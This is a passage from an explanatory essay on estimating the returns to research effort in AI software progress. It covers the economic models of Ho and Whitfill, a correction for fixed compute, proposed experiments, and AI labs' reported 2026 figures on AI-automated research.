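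Data from AI companies have a similar gap, because they leave out the academic research that the companies also use. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than the companies' own, so including them would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r.

Progress is just as hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each subfield, so they had to assume that software improved at a constant pace, although reasoning models may have sped it up. The rate is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 80% range runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year, which is almost a sixfold difference in exponential growth rates. Since r is proportional to the growth rate, this range alone gives r a log spread of about 0.7.

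If the measure of research effort is about as uncertain, the total log spread is about 1, and the other fields get a weight of about a third. With all four in the reference class, a direct estimate of 1.25 for r would become 1.05, with a 52% chance that r exceeds 1. The weight of a third depends on a guess about research effort, but it is more realistic than 5% or 15%.

### An error that more fields cannot correct

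Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate from OpenAI's own growth between 2022 and 2025. They put the growth rate of software efficiency at 1.1 a year in logarithmic terms, or about threefold. Compute spending grew at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight in research effort, on the reasoning that in a competitive market an input's share of spending reflects its contribution to output. The steady-growth formula then gives:

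r = 1.1 / (2/3 · 1.3 + 1/3 · 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This r applies when staff and compute grow together. If compute stops growing and only the number of AI researchers rises, r falls to a third of that value, or 0.32, which happens to match the estimate for the American economy. Ho and Whitfill point out that the same correction would also put their publication-based estimates below 1.

The result is sensitive to its inputs. Replacing the threefold yearly gain with Epoch AI's newer best guess of tenfold doubles both figures, to 2.0 and 0.67. The weight on compute comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, making compute's share 59%. Counting only research staff, and including their equity and other research costs, raises that share to about 75%. With the original threefold gain, r at fixed compute is 0.40 if compute's share is 59%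 and 0.23 if it is 75%.

The correction also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so it is too large if the true elasticity is above 1 and too small if the true elasticity is below 1.

Giving weight to the record of other fields does not remove this error, because their values of r also reflect spending on equipment and need a similar correction. If the correction is a factor of three everywhere, the prior falls from 0.73 to 0.24 and the direct estimate from 1.25 to 0.42. The combined estimate also falls to a third of its former value, whatever the weights. Averaging over more fields does not help, because it only reduces errors that differ between fields.

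Knowing r precisely would also not be enough to determine how fast any acceleration would be. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With that λ, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which they consider unrealistic, though they hope the ratio of λ to β, r, is more reliable than either exponent. Chan and colleagues calculated that a tenfold speed-up would take a year and a half. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but increases that time to more than two and a half years.

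### The case for experiments

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from existing records, and the next step is to run experiments. Staff, compute, data and algorithms all improved together in those records, but an experimenter can change one and hold the rest constant.

One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many improvements they find. Suppose some teams get a tenth of the usual compute, and λ = 1. If they take 2.5 times as long to make the same progress, compute has a weight of about 0.4 in research effort. If they take 4.6 times as long, its weight is about two-thirds. On the figures for OpenAI, the first result would imply an r of 0.64 at fixed compute, and the second an r of 0.32. Such a trial would reduce the uncertainty about compute's weight, which data from other fields can't do.

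They also want experiments that separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms, as Patel and Han have since done with small models. If most progress came from data, they would consider an explosion driven by software less likely, although AI systems might automate work on data too. A third kind of experiment would test how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers could make progress with small runs, and a fixed supply of compute would matter less.

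Few organisations have enough compute to test this at the largest scale, which takes as much as training a leading model. Small experiments could also miss the improvements that matter most. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson describes his University of Chicago team's finding that the algorithms that help most at scale also need the most compute to find and validate. Ho and Whitfill themselves don't expect experiments to settle the question, partly because the growth model may be wrong for a workforce that grows by orders of magnitude in a few years.

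A different kind of experiment tests whether AI systems can do the research at all. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can match an improvement from a recent paper they have never seen. The method in that unseen paper trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts reached 15% of the method's performance gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. This is useful evidence about when the feedback loop could close, but it doesn't measure r.

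### What AI companies reported in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, AI companies were publishing figures on how much AI contributed to their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI's compute had also grown, and the company expected overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

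OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, also tracked lines of code, experiments and an index of model capability. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs models. Anthropic's figures, cited by Chan and colleagues, show a faster change, with the share of research and development work that AI completed under only high-level supervision rising from 1% in March to 26% in August.

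Two statements from Google DeepMind seem to conflict, but both could be true. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work. In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI might do a large share of the work while the overall pace stays the same, because each improvement now takes more work. The pace may also have changed between the two statements.

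Neither statement is enough to determine r. A steady pace does not imply that r is below 1, as the record of chips shows, and a faster pace does not imply that r is above 1. For example, suppose that AI doubles a laboratory's research effort, which then stays at the new level, and that λ = 1. The growth rate of software efficiency doubles immediately, whatever the value of β. It returns to its old level once efficiency has risen by 26% if β = 3, doubled if β = 1, or increased 32-fold if β = 0.2.

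Outsiders would need to follow efficiency and research effort through several doublings, and separate out the contribution of new chips, to tell these cases apart. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report such figures in a standard form. They say better estimates of r require knowing how each company divides its research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers.
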